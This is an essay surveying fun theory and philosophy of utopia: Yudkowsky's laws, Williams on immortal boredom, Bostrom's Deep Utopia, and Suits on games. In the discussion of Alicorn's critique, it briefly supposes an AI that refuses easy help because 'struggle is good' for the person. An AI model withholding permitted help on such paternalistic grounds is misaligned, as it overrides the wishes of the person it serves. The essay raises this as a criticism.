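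This world does surprisingly well by the standards of *31 Laws of Fun*. Its people have hard problems with lasting consequences and must solve them on their own. The machine altered their bodies and surroundings but not their minds, and then it withdrew. One reader thought the arrangement did not sound so bad, because the effort to reunite men and women would give everyone a noble purpose.

But it plainly breaks the rule against perfect partners. The list recommends a nudge, but the machine solved the whole problem at once. It also broke up marriages without asking, though people are supposed to make their own destinies. And if *High Challenge* is right that a lover must be real, Stephen will lack something even if he ends up happy, as the machine forecast. He wants to be with Helen, and a similar feeling about somebody else would not give him that.

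None of the 31 rules requires a designer to ask people before changing their lives. The rule about destinies comes closest, but a designer could impose a terrible starting point and obey the rule from then on. In the story, the machine's maker wrote more than three times as many precautions as there are rules, but left out the one that almost everybody wanted. The machine knows that Stephen objects, but his objection is not on its list of prohibitions. *31 Laws of Fun* says that it is incomplete, and the story illustrates how badly things could go if someone treated such a list as instructions.

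### Advice to novelists

The list is meant for both authors and futurists, and a rule that suits one may not suit the other. Alicorn (2012) criticised the list in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, and a commenter called taw complained that both the list and Alicorn's post confused fictional utopias with real ones. Taw wrote that a world war makes a good story, but that months of negotiation over some boring legal document is a good way to resolve international conflicts. Taw also guessed that people in a real utopia would want to spend hundreds of hours watching kitten videos, which no literary utopia mentions. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* similarly argues that storytellers must keep giving their characters problems to hold an audience's attention, although some utopias would be good places to live.

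Yudkowsky does acknowledge some of these differences. He says that a real society might change people so that they did not mind being unnecessary, but that a story cannot change its human readers in this way. For the other rules, it helps to ask whether they would matter if nobody read about the place. The rule about challenge would, because a citizen with nothing worth doing would be bored even without readers. Readers may need to see the hero suffer before they care about him, but that gives the hero no reason to want pain. The advice in "Eutopia is Scary" to imagine a future that would shock its author also seems to be mostly about how to imagine well.

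### One person's idea of fun

Alicorn objects that the list fits some people much better than others. She does not want to spend centuries learning to whittle a flute before she can play one, and she points out that even our ancestors relied on others to play music and weave baskets. She often just wants people to tell her things. She also notes that the list recommends changing the environment before changing minds, yet proposes to nudge men and women closer together. She says she thought of alternatives to this nudge in three minutes, including perfect birth control, more privacy and better information about sex.

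Her best point is that somebody must choose each rule that denies people something, and some of those people will want it anyway. If an AI could easily help her but refuses because struggle is good for her, she will resent it, as she resented busywork at school.

Some commenters defended the list. Robert Miles thought she had misread the rule about the senses, which says only that a good world should resemble the ancestral savannah more than a windowless office does. Will Sawin suggested that rules could vary from person to person without each person choosing her own, so that someone who only wanted to play the flute could start with one. Vladimir Nesov said nobody should program these rules into an AI. He thought the sequence trains readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and that trying to write such rules by hand is one of the mistakes it warns against.

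Nesov's reply removes the threat of enforcement but leaves a conflict between Alicorn and *Harmful Options*. Yudkowsky's player finds the challenge less real if the easy corridor stays open, but Alicorn finds it fake if somebody closes the corridor. People can sometimes avoid both problems by closing the corridor themselves. Chess players who agree not to consult computers do not usually resent the rule, because they accepted it in order to play. But this works only for people who can make such an agreement and then stop thinking about the corridor.

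*A free Utopia*, a post from the same month, proposed doing without fun theory. Its four laws would forbid people to harm others, damage their property, restrict their freedom or plot to do any of these. The author presented the idea as a response to Alicorn's post, but she disowned it. These laws would let people live in very different ways, but they would not help someone who cannot resist an addictive drug and would never have tried it if it had been harder to get.

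Some contemplative traditions value peace of mind above striving, which raises a different doubt about temperament. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky asks why people in a good future should do things at all, instead of passively experiencing them as in Nirvana. He is not sure how to make a mind that only experiences things, since even the thoughts of a person lying in bed come from brain areas that evolved to solve problems. He does not want to be such a mind anyway. He suspects that Nirvana sounds like good news when people first hear of it, or that they believe they ought to want it.

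This is a weak reply to a Buddhist, who might not recognise Nirvana in that description. Meditating for decades is also very difficult, so the lives of people who do it may meet the rule about challenge better than Yudkowsky allows. A Buddhist could add that practice is supposed to cure, among other things, the desire to strive, and that people who still have this desire cannot judge what life is like without it. Yudkowsky could answer that people who have lost the desire may no longer be able to see what was good about it.

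### People with different minds

Many of the rules depend on facts about human psychology. People compare themselves with their neighbours, dislike being overshadowed and regret the options they turned down, probably in part because of how their ancestors lived. A society that could edit minds could remove these tendencies. The list sometimes allows for changes of this kind, for example to people's brains and bodies so that they can enjoy new kinds of challenge. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) go further and ask which activities different kinds of mind could do without getting bored. They start from the claim that infinitely many minds are possible, which makes it unlikely that a list written for one kind would suit all of them.

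A reader of *High Challenge* mentioned Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and gives himself new passions whenever he likes. For a while he might want nothing more than to make table legs on a lathe. Peer is never bored or jealous, and he does not care that a machine could make table legs faster. If that is a good life, a person could edit himself to avoid most of the problems that fun theory tries to solve.

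Two other readers, Kaj and Emile, argued about whether such people's contentment would prove anything. Kaj pointed out that people turned into "orgasmium", matter that feels only pleasure, would never want it to stop. Emile replied that people whose brains had been replaced with jelly would not object either. Emile is right that a lack of complaints proves little when a change has removed the ability to complain. But Peer can still think and could go back to his old interests if he wanted to, so his contentment is better evidence than their lack of complaints.

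Yudkowsky says that human nature does not justify anything by itself, but that his not wanting to become a happy blob is a justification. This gives him a good reason to refuse the change, but it gives no reason to someone who has already changed and is content, or who has been that way from birth. If she does not mind being overshadowed, the rule about superior minds does not protect her from anything.

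Whether she still needs real challenges and real friends depends on which theory of well-being is right. If hedonists or desire theorists are right, it depends on what she enjoys or wants. Only an objective list theory could make fun theory's rules apply to her regardless of her pleasures and desires.

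## Would an endless good life become boring?

According to fun theory, a good life needs challenges that stay new. Most people can find enough of them for eighty years, but people might live for eighty thousand years in a society that had cured ageing. Some philosophers think any human being would run out of things worth doing long before then, however good the surroundings.

### Elina Makropulos, aged 342

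The best-known argument for this view is in Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973). IEET, a technology-ethics institute, treats the paper as the starting point for all current discussion of whether immortality is desirable. Williams takes his example from a Leoš Janáček opera about Elina Makropulos, a celebrated singer who drank an elixir at 42 and has stayed 42 for three hundred years. Another dose would give her three hundred more, but she refuses it because nothing interests her any longer.

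Williams thinks an endless good life would become boring for anybody. He begins with the desires that give people a reason to live. Some desires don't, because they assume that a person will be alive anyway. A man may want to dress well if he reaches his nineties, for example, without this giving him a reason to live that long. Other desires, which Williams calls categorical, do give him a reason to go on living, such as wanting to bring up his daughter or finish a book. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, stresses that a mixture of projects and hopes is enough for most people, and that nobody needs one great project.

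Williams then argues that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is really the one who wanted it, and if it offers some hope for the things she cares about now. If Elina's character stays fixed, only certain things can interest her, and in three centuries she will have done them all. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, the person enjoying life may eventually have so little in common with the singer who drank the elixir that the singer had no reason to want that future. Williams thought both outcomes were bad, and concluded that no endless life is desirable for beings like us. He still considered death a misfortune for anyone who has categorical desires, and thought it tends to come either too early or too late.

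Williams's worry about change seems exaggerated, because people change a lot over ordinary lives. A girl of eight who wants a pony may become a woman of seventy who restores clocks. It is good for the girl to reach seventy, even though she has no interest in clocks. The philosopher Aaron Smuts makes a similar point when he describes a life in which new desires keep overlapping with old ones. Williams later allowed that a man might regain an interest in a distant version of himself if someone could fill in the steps between them.

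Gorman offers a better defence of the other half of the dilemma. There may be infinitely many things to do, but each person can come to care about only some of them, and she cannot acquire an interest just because she needs one. If Elina took up coin collecting in order to have a reason to live, she would value the coins only as a means to that end, much as a traveller values a seat on an aeroplane. New interests have to grow out of the ones she already has, and in some lives that growth may stop. Williams thought human psychology was such that it would stop in every life. His main example is Elina, a 342-year-old character in an opera, and nobody has observed a real person that old.

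### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) explains that he distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But good food, music and sex remain enjoyable if people space them out sensibly, and Fischer saw no reason why such pleasures could not continue forever.

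Gorman repeats a report that Derek Parfit said he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*. This is encouraging, but someone who hears the opera once a year from age 20 to 80 hears it about sixty times, compared with ten thousand times over ten thousand years.

Fischer also complained that Williams held immortality to a double standard. Williams demanded that an endless life contain something that would make boredom "unthinkable", although every ordinary life has dull afternoons and is still worth living. Gorman replies that Williams meant a different kind of boredom, in which an immortal might correctly feel that nothing is worth doing. The same feeling on a dull afternoon passes because it is mistaken.

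Gorman's best objection to repeatable pleasures is that boredom comes from a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. Someone who has seen her favourite film a hundred times may still think it is wonderful, but she has run out of ways to engage with it. Gorman thinks food or music could prevent permanent boredom only if it kept giving her something new to notice or attempt. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) reject the claim that immortality must be boring. They accuse people who make this claim of imagining human projects as books in a large but finite library. Gorman thinks the comparison is fair, and that an immortal would need at least one book that never ended and never became dull.

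This objection works well for films but less well for affection. A father who kisses his daughter goodnight for the thousandth time learns nothing from it, but he is not bored. Gorman claims that people can care only about what they find interesting, which does not seem true of this father. However, his daughter changes a little each month, and he might care less about the kiss if she stayed four years old for a century.

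Gorman thinks some pursuits could be endless. A painter may want to paint her best picture yet, and each success makes the next one harder. Someone who wants to do a good deed every day could keep finding new ones as other people's lives change, at least in a world where people still need help. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds the pursuit of knowledge, love and friendship. But a musician who wanted to master every instrument could not keep her project going by inventing new ones if they were only trumpets of slightly different lengths.

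Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but that nobody can know beforehand whether they would. In Gorman's example, a mortal life is worth 100, while the elixir brings either infinite good or infinite harm. Standard decision theory cannot assign a value to that gamble, so Gorman advises great caution. The example assumes that nobody can change their mind after drinking, but Elina's elixir lasted three hundred years, and she was free to refuse the next dose. If people can stop, the risk of eventual boredom gives them little reason to refuse the first three hundred years, though it is a reason to keep the option of stopping.

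### The 162,329th table leg

Yudkowsky raises the same problem with Peer, the maker of table legs in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*. In the passage quoted in *Complex Novelty*, Peer has carved 162,329 table legs. He has already written more than three hundred comic operas, proved new results in mathematics and studied the human brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because it suggests that a mind could run out of better things to do than carve table legs. One reader pointed out that software picks Peer's vocations at random, so he may not have run out of better things to do.

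Yudkowsky's answer depends on what counts as new. A table leg that differs slightly from the last one is a new object, but carving it teaches Peer nothing. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a person's first Rubik's Cube. Someone who works on it for long enough discovers that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that no sequence will reach certain positions. Learning is enjoyable but uses up what there is to learn, so a person learns much less from a second scrambled cube, though it may still be fun to solve.

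This seems to mean that clever people run out of fun sooner, since they learn faster. Peer could solve his problem by becoming too stupid to remember how to carve. But a chimpanzee will probably never understand a Rubik's Cube, even though it can stay busy for a lifetime with tasks that would bore a human. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy, while others that used to be impossible become only very hard. Yudkowsky thinks the gains are much larger than the losses. A mind that kept growing need not run out of worthwhile problems, as one that stayed the same size eventually might.

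Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deliberately low guess. The number of problems a mind can represent doubles with each bit of information it can hold, but he supposes that the number worth solving grows only with the square of the mind's size. A mind twice as large would then have four times as many worthwhile problems. These would last it twice as long if it also learned twice as fast, but no longer than before if it learned four times as fast. He has no measurements of how quickly worthwhile problems or learning speed increase with a mind's size, and his main evidence is that humans seem to have more ways of having fun than chimpanzees do.

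Growth also brings back Williams's worry about becoming somebody else. Yudkowsky thinks people might have to move on from each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of what it offered, which he finds sad. Williams's later remark suggests this would be less troubling if they could see how each change led to the next.

### Busy Beavers

Even a growing mind would run out of deep ideas to discover if their number were finite. Yudkowsky imagines someone who has learned them all and has only trivial facts left to discover, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He uses the Busy Beaver numbers to suggest that this would never happen.

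A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a short table of rules. It has a fixed number of states, and its current state determines which rules it uses. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for N is the largest number of steps that any machine with N states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. For one, two, three and four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, mathematicians believed that the number for five was 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved this in 2024. For six, the lower bound he gave had 2,880 digits.

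No single program can compute the whole Busy Beaver sequence. If one could, anybody could find out whether a machine ever stops by running it for the Busy Beaver number of steps for its size and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every machine. Any fixed method must therefore fail somewhere in the sequence, and going further requires a new one. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that there could be an endless series of deep insights, none of which follows from those before it, though he calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive.

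The argument shows that nobody could finish mathematics with one method, but not that we would learn something deep from each new number. The proof for five states needed computers to sort through many millions of machines, and much of that work was routine. The argument also assumes unlimited time, and the numbers soon become so large that nothing in the physical universe could run the machines to the end.

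Even endless insight might not be endlessly enjoyable. One reader said that spending eternity on theorems that made his life no easier horrified him more than becoming a blob of pure pleasure. Yudkowsky expects this complaint and says he has dealt only with how much novelty is available. Most people would want some of that novelty to come from friendships, stories and places, and no theorem guarantees an endless supply of those.

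### Does life have to keep getting better?

People also get used to things that are not repetitive. This is called hedonic adaptation, or the "hedonic treadmill", an idea that *The hedonic treadmill dilemma* traces to the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell in 1971. Adaptation has limits, since escaping poverty does make people happier, according to Experimental History's *The Five Tools of Hedonic Design*.

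According to a later summary of *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky thinks animals rarely gain an evolutionary advantage from resting happily with what they have, so it is not surprising that a new sports car seems less wonderful after a month. He is reluctant to remove this tendency to adapt altogether, because that would come close to removing boredom. Instead, he asks whether a person could stay ahead of adaptation by reaching each new level of happiness before getting used to the last.

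The difficulty is compound growth. A life that improves by 1 per cent a year is twice as good after 70 years, about 21,000 times as good after 1,000 years, and more than 10^43 times as good after 10,000 years. A human brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms and the Milky Way roughly 10^68. If the value of a life is proportional to the amount of matter its mind uses, a mind that began with one brain would need the entire galaxy after about 9,700 years. The summary similarly concludes that if minds need exponentially more resources to keep living well, even a galaxy would last each of them only thousands of years.

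Improvement could be slower. If each year added 1 per cent of the original life's value, rather than 1 per cent of the previous year's, the life would be only 11 times as good after 1,000 years. But by then each year would be less than 0.1 per cent better than the one before, and she might not notice the improvement.

Multiples may also be the wrong way to measure a life. It is hard to say what would make one day 21,000 times as good as another. Someone might want only for each decade to be better than the last, which is possible even if there is a limit to how good life can get. The series one half, three quarters, seven eighths and so on keeps rising but never passes one.

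Or a mind could grow in a way that uses its resources more efficiently. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a mind can be in. If each bit also doubled the value of its life, that value could grow by 1 per cent a year with only one more bit every 70 years, and a galaxy's resources could support this growth for an unimaginably long time. But it is hard to believe that one more bit could make anyone's life twice as good. Yudkowsky also doubts that raising a number in a digital pleasure centre would feel like greater happiness.

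A good life may not have to keep improving. If people adapted back to a very high level of happiness, they could stay there for centuries with little to complain about. Old pleasures also become more enjoyable again after a break. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that strawberries eaten every six months might never taste quite as good as the first ones, but would not have to keep getting worse.

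### Feeling bored and living a monotonous life

A society that could edit brains could cure boredom directly. The edit would change how Peer felt about table legs, but he would still be carving them. A varied life can also feel boring, as when a teenager on a voyage round the world is bored in every port. A hedonist would be satisfied once Peer enjoyed his work, but someone whose objective list of goods included variety or understanding would say that his life was missing something, however happy he was.

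Forgetting has a similar effect. Gorman considers a woman who learns the piano, gets tired of it, and a thousand years later has forgotten enough to learn it again with pleasure. She could go on like this without ever feeling bored, even though her life repeats itself. If she is astute, she may suspect that she has done all this before, and Gorman thinks some people would then find the repetition futile while others would not mind.

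Whether a life is monotonous depends on what counts as repetition. Gorman quotes the philosopher Timothy Chappell, who asked whether hearing an opera twice is repetition if the production and the cast are the same. The answer depends on how much detail one includes in describing the two evenings. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes a hypothetical conscious chess computer that enjoys every game as a new contest, until it watches its own program and sees the same few routines running over and over.

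He proposes that people should not get bored with things as basic as breathing or as general as thinking. Between these extremes, an activity should become boring when a person has nothing left to learn from it. Playing one level of a video game forever would be monotonous even if the colours changed slightly each time. On this view, whether an activity is monotonous depends on what a person already knows, but not on how she feels about it.

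Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave people boredom to make them explore, and that they now want novelty for its own sake. But an intelligent creature that cared only about results would look for better methods until further searching was no longer worthwhile, and then use the best one forever. Aliens without our taste for novelty might spend their entire history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found.

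The first reader to comment asked whether humans in general get bored this way or just Yudkowsky, since plenty of people are happy to win in the same way year after year. Another compared people who play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have each new *Final Fantasy*, and argued that it would be a waste to give the first group a 777th sequel. Yudkowsky could reply that no two races are quite the same and that players learn more than they realise. But if people differ this much in how much novelty they want, the amount that lasts one person a thousand years might last another a hundred thousand.

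### Bostrom on interest and tea

In passages quoted by steve.blog (2024), Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* also considers whether we enjoy novelty because a habit of learning helped our ancestors. Bostrom expects interest to decline quickly over a long life. He tells his students, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If he is right, most people lose a great deal of novelty before they start school, yet few conclude that the rest of life is not worth living. He hopes that being able to think about more complicated things partly makes up for the loss.

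He makes a similar forecast for history as a whole. Objective interestingness, he writes, will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade and then fall below the level of even fairly stagnant periods of the past, because people or machines may already have made the most important discoveries. The reviewer at steve.blog thinks this is patently false, since ideas can be combined endlessly. But many combinations would be like a second scrambled cube, a new arrangement from which anyone would learn little, so the number of combinations doesn't settle whether he is right.

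Bostrom's forecast is about discoveries that are new to everybody. Someone born after the last of them could still spend centuries learning what others had found, just as schoolchildren now enjoy geometry that is over two thousand years old. A reader of *Complex Novelty* doubted that this would be enough. If people could copy an insight straight into their brains, he argued, learning it slowly would be a kind of pretence. That would trouble people who want to be first more than people who want to understand. Bostrom also asks whether an astronomically large population would use up the opportunities to be interesting, which would be another problem for people who want to be first.

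Astral Codex Ten reports his suggestion that people who ran out of art could adjust their standards and learn to appreciate finer and finer differences. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of a video game with slightly different colours. It would help only if the finer differences gave people something to understand, as they can for a violinist who hears details in a recording that most listeners miss.

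Bostrom thinks a life without further growth need not be tedious. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing although the rules that produce them stay the same. He also thinks people may be able to have enough fulfilment, though never enough interest, so a life could become less interesting without becoming less fulfilling.

His example of a pleasure that renews itself is a cup of tea. Someone who drinks her 162,330th cup on her 200th birthday may value it as much as one she drank a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, presumably on purpose. Unlike Peer, she doesn't need to change her brain to enjoy the tea, and drinking it takes only a few minutes of her day. Tea alone would be a poor reason to live for another century, but she might have other reasons, such as wanting to know how her friend's new play turned out.

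## What would people do if machines did everything better?

Someone who lives for centuries may look forward to a friend's new play, but the friend may see no point in writing it if a machine could write a better one in a second. Bostrom devotes most of *Deep Utopia* to this difficulty, which he calls "the problem of utopia", the one that remains after people have solved all the others. The book is a week of lectures by a fictional, older Bostrom, with interruptions from students, and it explores many answers without settling on one.

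### Five levels of utopia

Bostrom sorts utopias into five levels. At the lowest, people govern themselves well and treat one another kindly, but they still have to work and still run short of things. *Walden Two* belongs here, as do most older utopias. At the second level, everyone has plenty, though some may have to work to produce it. At the third, machines do all the paid work. At the fourth, which Bostrom calls post-instrumental, nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. Daniel S. Smith uses Bill Gates to explain this level in a blog post for The Times of Israel. Gates does not need a job, but he still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental utopia, he could skip both and have cleaner teeth and stronger muscles than before. At the fifth level, which Bostrom calls plastic, people can also reshape their own bodies, feelings and desires.

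Even the highest level would not satisfy what Keynes called relative needs. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds that land would stay scarce, so people might spend much of their new wealth on housing. But people who wanted more would not go back to work, because nobody would pay them for work that machines do better.

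The average working week in rich countries has already fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40, according to The Economist. Bostrom thinks people have nevertheless taken most of their gains as extra consumption rather than leisure. Ginevra Davis wrote much of *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, her review of Bostrom's book for Arena Magazine, upstairs in a sandwich shop. She sat among office workers who ate healthy-ish lunches and looked at their phones, and she could not tell whether it was heaven or hell.

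### Losing a job and losing the point

Bostrom calls the disappearance of jobs shallow redundancy. It would be a serious loss for people who get more than money from their work. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) says work can also provide a sense of purpose, self-fulfilment and a direction in life, though it warns that writers use "meaning" inconsistently. Agatonović (2025), in a paper on Bostrom's book, also treats work as a traditional means of self-realisation.

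A few jobs might survive. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom guesses that people will still want human priests, prostitutes and politicians, even if machines could do the same work. The reviewer Calum Chace thinks conscious machines would take over even the jobs that depend on having a mind. Whether they would depends on what customers want. A parishioner might accept a conscious machine as a confessor if he wants someone capable of pity, but probably not if he wants a fellow sinner.

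For everybody else, Bostrom recommends a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation. Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive. The Economist suggests looking at people who already live without ordinary jobs, such as aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired. Many of them live well, but their lives differ a lot from life in a solved world. Aristocrats knew that other people ranked below them, monks believe that God wants their prayers, and many retired people care for grandchildren or look back on forty years of useful work.

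Deep redundancy is the loss of any practical reason for people to do things for themselves, such as shopping, exercise and study. An algorithm could choose clothes that people would like better than any they would have picked. Tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept. Machines might also write new knowledge straight into their brains, though Bostrom expects this to be extremely difficult. The machines would have to determine how billions or trillions of connections are configured, work out what those connections encode, find changes that add the knowledge without damaging memories or personality, and then make those changes. Until that is possible, he says, the best way to get something into a brain is to read, talk and think, so study might remain useful for longer than most activities.

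Suppose a woman has always gone running before breakfast, and says she does it to keep fit, sleep better and clear her head. Robots can take care of her fitness and sleep, and in a plastic utopia an adjustment to her mind would clear her head. She may then realise that she also runs to see the river at dawn, or to talk to the friend who comes with her. Or she may find no reason left, in which case she was wrong to think she ran for the sake of running. Davis reports that Bostrom finds this pattern in many activities that people call valuable in themselves.

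### Who should bring up the child?

Parenting is the most troubling of Bostrom's cases, because many parents are sure that nothing could replace them. In his example, a robot nanny changes nappies, teaches and comforts better than either parent, and even has the right flaws for a child to learn from. Arena Magazine concludes that what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would then always do the child some harm.

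"Harm" may be too strong a word. A father today does not harm his daughter by raising her himself, even if the couple next door would be slightly more patient. But if children raised by robots grew up much happier and healthier than other children, a father who insisted on doing everything himself would begin to look selfish.

In the interview with Bi, Bostrom replies that a parent and child have a relationship worth continuing. A robot might be better in some respects, but replacing the father would end that relationship, even if the robot looked exactly like him and nobody noticed the switch. Someone who cares about truth in relationships would also object to the deception.

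This is a good answer for a six-year-old whose father has read to her every night, but a weaker one for a newborn. If a robot cared for the newborn from the first day, it would be the one who had that relationship with her by the time she was six. Her parents would need another reason to start raising her themselves, such as wanting to know her, or the chance that she would later wish they had brought her up.

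Parents could also share the work with a robot, leaving it the feeds at three in the morning and keeping the bedtime stories. But Chace also reports Bostrom's point that parenting takes up too little of a very long life to give it a purpose. A couple who spent 22 years bringing up two children and lived for a thousand years would have spent about 2 per cent of their lives on it.

### Pleasure, beauty and something to do

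Bostrom answers the threat of deep redundancy with "five rings of defence", as quoted in The Independent, each adding to the one before. Astral Codex Ten interprets them as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he told Clearer Thinking is intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important single thing in utopia. He also said that people who look down on pleasure might change their minds if they tried some. That would prove little, since people who try heroin may also come to think better of it. Pleasure would remove boredom and misery, and the right changes to the brain could even make everything feel meaningful, but pleasure would not give people anything to be pleased about.

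Bostrom therefore adds "experience texture", the content of an experience as opposed to how good it feels. People could take pleasure in beauty, in understanding a truth or in admiring goodness, much as some traditions imagine the blessed contemplating God. With larger minds, they could appreciate music or mathematics that nobody can follow now. Astral Codex Ten points out that plenty of scholars spend their lives appreciating great books and nobody thinks those lives are meaningless. But scholars also teach, write and argue with one another, and many would be unhappy if they could only read.

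People could still do autotelic activities, which they do for their own sake and not for the result. *New Book Summary* gives games, art and relationships as examples. A man who sings in the bath does it because he enjoys singing, so a machine that sings better is no use to him. Activities like this can take a lot of time and skill. But many of them, such as strolling along a canal, have no goal that a person could fail to reach, and people who enjoy striving would soon want one.

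The fourth defence is artificial purpose, a goal that people adopt so that they can pursue it. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs a ball to go into eighteen holes, but a golfer who decides to put it there has something to aim at. In a solved world she could have a machine place the ball in each hole, so her goal has to include limits on how she reaches it, such as getting the ball round herself using only a club. No machine can do that for her, though the outcome still matters only because she decided that it should.

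### The Grasshopper's games

The philosopher Bernard Suits explored this question in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). In Aesop's fable, the ants work all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper starves. Suits's Grasshopper is a philosopher who would rather die than work, and his disciples try to understand why.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "game" as an example of a word that no single definition fits. Suits defined it anyway. A game, he argued, has four elements:

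- a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole
- means that the rules allow, such as hitting the ball with a club
- rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole
- players who accept those rules because the rules make the activity possible

His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

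The definition matters for utopia because Suits thought that playing games would be the only thing left to do there. In his utopia, computers supply any object as soon as somebody wishes for it, everyone is in perfect psychological health, and people already know everything. The Grasshopper reasons that nobody would have to work, nobody would need help, and scientists would have nothing to discover. He even doubts that there would be art, since artists depict hopes, failures and sorrows that utopians no longer have. But people would still want to strive, and a game gives them a goal while letting them value the striving itself. For example, a man who builds his house by hand when he could get one by wishing for it is playing a game of carpentry.

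Suits claims too much for games. Listening to a string quartet and lying in the grass with somebody you love are not games by his definition, because they involve no unnecessary obstacles. To make his case, he would have to show that such things could not fill much of a life. Bostrom leaves room for them under pleasure, the texture of experience, and autotelic activity, meaning activity done for its own sake.

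Suits also worried that his utopians would find games empty. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines that most people cannot go on living unless they believe they are useful. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than those the computers make, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. Then they ban the computers, and everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are necessary work. The Grasshopper also has a recurring dream in which he convinces people, one after another, that they have been playing games all their lives, and each person vanishes once convinced.

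According to the Grasshopper, the carpenters are still playing a game after the ban, but they don't know it. This is hard to reconcile with Suits's definition, which says that players accept the rules because they want to play. These carpenters build because they think people need houses, and once the computers are gone, people do need them. But that need exists only because of a law that people could repeal, and the carpenters would probably stop feeling useful if there were a public debate about repealing it.

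Astral Codex Ten raises a more practical doubt about whether sport would stay interesting. Success in weightlifting depends mostly on biology and training. If scientists understood both completely, a computer could predict without error what each lifter would be able to lift in two years. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor might buy the best one.

Rules could deal with the robot bodies, just as some sailing races require identical boats. Perfect prediction would be a harder problem, because a contest loses much of its excitement if everyone knows who will win. Machines that only play better are less of a threat. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That is good evidence that people will go on playing, but most chess players also have jobs or families and do not rely on chess to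 give their lives purpose.

### Danaher's virtual utopia

John Danaher gave games a larger role in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Mindscape's *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* introduces him as a law lecturer in Galway whose research overlaps with philosophy. He thinks the end of paid work would be good, because work makes many people's lives worse and is likely to become more unpleasant. He is much less happy about automation in the rest of life, because machines that make the discoveries and settle the moral problems cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People then receive good things without bringing them about.

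Danaher considers two remedies. The first is a cyborg utopia, in which people would combine with machines to keep up with them. He sees the attraction, but thinks the technology might not arrive in time and that it might carry over the competitive habits of the working world. In Bostrom's solved world, this remedy would work only for people who changed enough to match the machines.

Danaher prefers a virtual utopia, in which people give up trying to be useful and put their energy into games and similar pursuits. He calls it virtual because little of practical importance depends on the results. Some of these pursuits might take place in computer simulations, but a game of football on grass would count too. He argues that such a life still contains real skill, friendships and virtues.

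He is probably right about skill and friendship, and about some of the virtues. A team captain can be fair to a weak player or bully him, and her choice matters to him. The stakes of a game are never quite trivial, because other players can be hurt. But courage and generosity seem harder to practise when nobody is in danger and everyone has plenty.

### Gifts, promises and traditions

Bostrom's last defence relies on other people. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking, he gives the simplest case. If B cares about A, and A wants B to do something without help, then B has a purpose that she did not invent and cannot hand over to a machine without defeating it. He admits that the example sounds a bit hokey, but thinks subtler versions are common. Greenberg suggests a wedding speech. If a guest lets an AI write it, the couple may be disappointed even if the speech is very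 good, because they wanted him to think about them.

Traditions also give people a reason to do things themselves. If people built robots to perform their grandparents' rituals, most would not feel they had kept the tradition alive. Bostrom thinks there may be many more such reasons, which he calls quiet values, including honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. It would be odd to worry much about the shape of one's life while children are starving, but it might be appropriate to care about it a great deal if nobody were starving or in pain.

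Unlike golf, this makes it matter to somebody else again that a particular person acts. It still does not let anyone cure a disease or make a great discovery. Astral Codex Ten replies that most people never do those things anyway. But most people do support a family, look after the sick or keep the water running, and those contributions would be lost too.

The same reviewer finds some of Bostrom's examples a little gimmicky. In one, a person might pledge to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save from sadness. Religious ritual is a more natural example, because a robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on a person's behalf. The reviewer worries that very intelligent people would find out which religion was true. If none was, the rituals would lose their point, and if one was, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. The worry about church seems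 exaggerated, since plenty of believers already feel certain and still find worship moving.

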